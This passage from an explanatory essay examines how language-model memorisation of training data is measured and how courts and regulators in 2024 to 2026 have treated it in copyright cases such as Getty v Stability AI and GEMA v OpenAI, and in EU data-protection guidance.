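The thresholds for single books are less certain than those for Wikipedia. Each depends on the most predictable passage in one comparison book, and another book by the same author could have given a different one. But even with a threshold 100,000 times higher, 55.6% of *The Da Vinci Code* still counts as memorised.

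Better decoding methods can recover some text that random sampling would miss. According to Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, when sampling has about a 0.1% chance of producing a near-exact copy of a suffix, and so would need about a thousand attempts, beam search can often produce one in a single attempt.

Luo and colleagues found a related effect in diffusion language models, which start from masked tokens and fill them in over several steps. They proved that if extra correct context never makes a token harder to recover, then recovering tokens in the same order but in smaller steps can't lower the chance of an exact match. In one example, an 8-billion-parameter model reproduced an email address from its training data when it filled in the tokens over several steps, but got it wrong in a single step with the same weights. An extraction rate therefore depends on both the model and how it is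 used, and a low rate may reflect the method.

### Measures that disagree

Even with full access to a model's training, researchers can reach opposite conclusions about what it has memorised. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, compared three definitions on the same training runs:

- Under the recollection measure, a string is memorised once the model's loss on it falls below a fixed value.
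- Under the counterfactual measure, the loss must be lower than that of a second model at the same stage of training, whose data left the string out.
- Under the contextual measure, the loss must be lower than the second model's loss at any stage.

Suppose the loss threshold for recollection is 0.2. A string with a loss of 0.1 counts as memorised by recollection, even if the second model also reaches 0.1 without training on it. A string with a loss of 0.3 does not, but it counts as memorised by the other two measures if the second model's loss on it never falls below 0.5.

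Ghosh and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on strings from an artificial language with known grammar rules, and followed three strings that appeared with different frequencies. Measured by recollection, the most frequent string was memorised first, after 6 passes through the data, and the others after 10 and 12. The other two measures reversed the order. They count a string as memorised only when the model predicts it better than a second model that was not trained on it. A frequent string in this language shares most of its rules with other strings, so the second model could already predict it well.

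As the training set grew from 16 strings to 1,024, memorisation increased according to the recollection measure but decreased according to the other two. The larger set contained more repetition, which lowered the loss on repeated strings, but the model also learned more about the language from it.

Extraction tests resemble the recollection measure because they measure only whether the model outputs the text. Their finding that repetition increases memorisation doesn't necessarily hold for the other two measures. It should hold for all three when the text is a random secret, because nothing else in the data helps to predict a random number. But for a common phrase or a standard legal notice, much of the apparent memorisation could disappear once the measure accounts for what the model learned from other texts.

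The counterfactual and contextual measures are closer to excess memorisation, but they require training a second model for each string. Ghosh and colleagues avoided this by using unseen strings of the same frequency for comparison, which worked because they knew the language's exact rules. A researcher testing whether a commercial model has memorised a novel has no equivalent strings to compare. The recollection measure is also more relevant to a person whose address a model can recite, whether the model stored the address or worked it out from other pages.

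## 2024–2026: whether a model contains its training data, in law

Courts have begun to ask whether, under copyright law, a file of weights is itself a copy of works in the training data. Lemley and Cooper explain that if it is, a developer makes a copy by creating the model, and a company makes another by downloading the weights to its server. Both infringe copyright even if nobody prompts the model for the work, unless an exception such as fair use applies. If the weights hold only information that could help to produce the work, the output may infringe but the model probably doesn't. Courts paid little attention to this question until November 2025, when judges in London and Munich gave apparently opposite answers within a week of each other.

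### Getty Images v Stability AI

The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, in the English High Court, claiming among other things that the finished model was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had brought into the United Kingdom. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) quotes the main passages of the judgment of 4 November 2025. The judge accepted that a copy can exist in any electronic medium, including cloud storage, but an article can be an infringing copy only if it contains a copy or once did. In an earlier case, *Sony v Ball*, a memory chip was an infringing copy only while it held the copied data. The judge adopted the experts' account that Stable Diffusion learns statistical patterns instead of storing images, and concluded that its weights "have never contained or stored an infringing copy".

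The evidence included a comparison of file sizes. The training images took up about 220 terabytes, about 64,000 times as much as the 3.44 gigabytes of weights. The weights are therefore too small to hold all the images, but 3.44 gigabytes is enough for 34,400 images of 100 kilobytes each. The comparison doesn't show whether the model retained any of Getty's photographs.

The judge accepted that such models can memorise, for example when the same watermark appears on many training images. But Getty had neither alleged nor proved that Stable Diffusion had memorised any of the works in the case.

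### GEMA v OpenAI

GEMA, which collects royalties for composers and lyricists in Germany, sued OpenAI in Munich over nine song lyrics. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, reports that GEMA asked ChatGPT for the lyrics with simple prompts, such as a request for the chorus of "Atemlos". ChatGPT reproduced some lyrics exactly and others with small changes.

The Munich Regional Court ruled on 11 November 2025 that OpenAI's models contained reproductions of song lyrics. It compared the lyrics with the models' outputs and ruled out coincidence because the songs were too long and complex. According to Taylor Wessing's translation, the court found that the lyrics were "reproducibly contained in the model and thus embodied in it", and considered it irrelevant whether one calls this storing data or reflecting learned patterns. OpenAI had objected that ChatGPT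 only strings together likely words and doesn't always give the same answer. The court held that a reproduction can exist even if people need technical help to perceive it.

The court's argument from length is sound. If a good language model that has never seen a lyric needs 3 bits per token to encode it, the chance that the model produces 200 tokens of it exactly is one in 2⁶⁰⁰. The chance is about one in a billion for a line of ten tokens, and much higher for a common phrase.

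Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde*, a critical commentary, objects that the court relied on a curated set of screenshots. Choosing the best of many outputs makes a chance match more likely, but only in proportion to their number, so picking the best of 1,000 can account for about 10 of the 600 bits. The selection matters more for judging how easily an ordinary user would get the lyrics.

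OpenAI also relied on the European Union's exception for text and data mining, which permits copying works to analyse them by computer. The court held that the exception covers preparing the training data but not memorisation. It counted learning rules of syntax, common terms and relationships between meanings as analysis, but not taking whole lyrics into the parameters. This resembles the distinction between learning a distribution and excess memorisation, although the court drew it without any measurement.

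### How far the two courts disagree

Much of the difference between the two decisions comes from the evidence. The Munich court had outputs that matched the works in the case, and the High Court had no such outputs. Taylor Wessing considers the two courts' approaches comparable and says the difference in proof appears to have been decisive.

The two rulings may still differ in law. The Munich court's test is met if the model can reproduce a work, however its parameters represent it. The High Court asked whether the weights had ever stored a copy, and it treated learned statistics as something other than storage. The judge did not have to decide whether the ability to regenerate an image amounts to storing it, because Getty had not shown that a simple prompt produced one of its photographs.

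The claims also differed. Getty's concerned dealing in an article that is an infringing copy, while GEMA's concerned the act of reproduction.

### GEMA v Suno

On 31 July 2026, the Munich court applied the same reasoning to music. GEMA had sued Suno, an American company that offers a music generator, over six compositions, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) notes that Suno did not dispute training on these works. The model was on servers in Germany, so the court could treat the memorised works as reproductions made there.

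Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* describes the evidence in GEMA's case against Suno. Each prompt contained a song's lyrics, its title and a musical style, but nothing about melody, harmony or rhythm. GEMA ran each prompt between 4 and 176 times and submitted the outputs most like the originals. Suno argued that its weights held only learned patterns and that GEMA's narrow prompts had caused the resemblance. The court rejected both arguments. Morrison Foerster expects the court's view of the prompts to be a focus of any appeal.

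Repeated attempts are a weak explanation for a long match. If a model that had not been trained on a song had a one-in-a-million chance of producing something as similar, the chance in 176 attempts would be only about one in 5,700. A better objection is that the prompts contained the lyrics, which fix the number of syllables and suggest where the stresses fall, so a model could get some of the rhythm right without having memorised the song. Lyrics reveal much less about the tune. A fair test would give the model lyrics of unreleased songs in the same style and measure how close its melodies come to the real ones.

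The German court compared the model to JPEG images and MP3 recordings, which also discard some of the original, according to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026). The High Court had no memorised work before it in *Getty*, so the article overstates the conflict when it calls the German ruling a direct contradiction of that case.

None of these judgments is the last word:

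| Case | Evidence of memorised works | Decision on the weights | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Getty v Stability AI* | None for the works in the case | Not an infringing copy | Appeal listed for 10 November 2026 |
| *GEMA v OpenAI* | Lyrics in response to simple prompts | Contain reproductions | Under appeal |
| *GEMA v Suno* | Recognisable music after repeated prompts | Contain reproductions | Not final |

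Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* also places Getty's appeal in that week of November.

### Like Company v Google

The Munich court declined to refer *GEMA v OpenAI* to the Court of Justice of the European Union, partly because a Hungarian case already pending there raised similar questions. In that case, the publisher Like Company accuses Google of using its news articles to train Gemini and reproducing them in the chatbot's answers.

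The Court of Justice of the European Union has not yet ruled. Its adviser on the case, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, gave a non-binding opinion on 3 November 2026. The Court's press summary, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), reports that he advised the judges to reject the questions about training as hypothetical, because there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. He added that the exception for text and data mining generally permits training on protected works. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, notes that the exception requires lawful access, which rules out obvious pirate sites.

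The *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) also discusses the trained model itself, but warns that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional. The judgment may therefore leave the status of weights undecided.

The questions he considers relevant concern articles that Gemini retrieves from the web when a user asks about the news. An answer based on a retrieved article is not evidence that the weights contain that article. He proposes that such an answer can infringe the publisher's rights if it reuses the article's wording recognisably enough to replace the original, but not if it only reports the facts.

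### Probabilistic copies

American courts have not yet decided whether a model is a copy of the works it has memorised. In *Kadrey v Meta* (June 2025), the judge considered memorisation only as a possible source of harm to the market for the plaintiffs' books. An expert could not extract more than fifty words and punctuation marks of these books from any Llama model. That fits Cooper and colleagues' later results for Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim* but not those for *Harry Potter*, so a finding about one author's books can't be assumed to hold for another's.

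Lemley and Cooper think courts applying current American law will most likely take a functional approach, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. They find this result unsatisfying as policy. (Lemley has represented defendants in several of these lawsuits, including Meta in *Kadrey*, but had no clients as of July 2026.) The US Copyright Office has taken a broader view, reasoning that weights are fixed in a tangible medium, so anything they contain is a fixed copy too.

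A functional test would need a limit on the effort allowed to extract a work, since some memorised passages can be extracted immediately and others are practically impossible to sample. The result would also depend on the decoding method. If a better method makes a work easy to extract, unchanged weights could become a copy years after training.

*The Files are in the Computer* (2024), by Cooper and James Grimmelmann, puts less weight on how easily a work can be extracted. Under its definition, a model has memorised a work if someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it from the model, by any means. Cooper and Grimmelmann conclude that such a model is a copy of the work in copyright law, even if it never outputs it. But "any means" can't include unlimited guessing, because a program that lists every possible text eventually prints every novel without using the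 weights. The test therefore has to depend on how much of the work the weights supply.

The opposing view is that weights hold statistics and a copy exists only once the model generates one. Okoń, in *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law*, questions whether a probabilistic and imperceptible encoding should count as a reproduction. Imperceptibility can't be decisive, since nobody can hear an MP3 file without a decoder either. The objection that the encoding is probabilistic is stronger. An MP3 file plays the same song every time, whereas a model may need a long passage from a book as a prompt and still continue it correctly only occasionally. In that case the user supplies part of the copy. If the model can recite a text from a few words, calling the weights statistics rather than a copy makes little practical difference.

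### Personal data and Opinion 28/2024

A related question in data protection law is whether a model contains personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation doesn't apply to a model itself if the model is anonymous, meaning that nobody can reasonably obtain personal data from it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, set out a test for anonymity in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the Irish regulator's request.

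The Board concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. To count as anonymous, the model must make it insignificantly likely, for any person in the training data, that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model, including by probabilistic methods, or obtain it through queries, intentionally or not. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and technology available. They decide case by case, looking at the choice of training data, the training method, safeguards on outputs and tests against attacks such as membership inference and reconstruction.

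The Board's test is closer to the chance of a successful guess than to mutual information, which does not account for cost. In Tan and colleagues' experiment with planted secrets, the model was far more likely to generate the numbers repeated most often in training. An average over all the secrets would hide the people most exposed, whereas the Board's test applies to each person.

The burden of proof also differs between copyright and data protection law. Getty lost its copyright claim against Stability AI partly because it had no evidence of memorised photographs. Under the Board's opinion, a developer that claims its model is anonymous has to document why. If a regulator can't confirm the claim, for example because the developer ran no tests, it may find the developer in breach of its duty of accountability.

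Differential privacy fits the Board's test better than a measure of total memorisation in bits, because its guarantee covers every record. But the guarantee is weaker for a person whose details appear in many records.

### Bit counts as evidence

A count in bits could rule out some claims about how much a model holds. Suppose a publisher alleges that an adapter with 2 million parameters contains 1,000 novels, each with 300,000 bits that a good language model can't predict, for a total of 300 million bits. At 3.4 bits per parameter, the highest figure Tan and colleagues measured for an adapter, it has room for about 22 of them. That isn't a strict limit, because different training might store more. Lemley and Cooper similarly warn against treating Morris and colleagues' 3.6 bits per parameter as a general fact about language models, since it comes from small models under very specific training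 conditions. The adapter's file size does set a strict limit. At 16 bits per parameter, it can't hold more than 32 million bits, or about 106 novels. Neither figure covers the base model, which may already have memorised the books.

For a claim about a single work, codelength is more useful than capacity. Suppose a reference model that was not trained on a lyric needs 600 bits to encode it, and the defendant's model needs 40. The defendant's model would generate the full lyric about once in a trillion attempts, so sampling would almost certainly not produce it. Yet general knowledge of the language can't plausibly explain a saving of 560 bits. Under Lemley and Cooper's functional test, the model might still not contain a copy of the lyric, but the defendant could hardly deny that the model had memorised it.

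An expert needs the model's token probabilities to make this calculation. Anyone can get them for an open-weight model, but a claimant suing the developer of a closed model might need a court order. Simmons & Simmons expect expert evidence to be critical in future cases, and disclosure of internal documents may also matter. The parties will probably argue most about which reference model to use, especially for famous songs, which the reference model may also have memorised.

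The number of bits also doesn't show what kind of information the weights hold. Copyright protects the way an author expresses something, but not the facts. A hundred bits about a news article could describe either its exact wording or the names and dates in it, so a court would still have to compare the texts.

An average can't show that a particular work or person is absent. A ten-digit telephone number would take up only about a billionth of the estimated capacity of a model with 8 billion parameters. The file-size comparison in *Getty* has the same weakness. Getty's claim about the weights would have been much harder to dismiss if the model had reproduced even one of its photographs.
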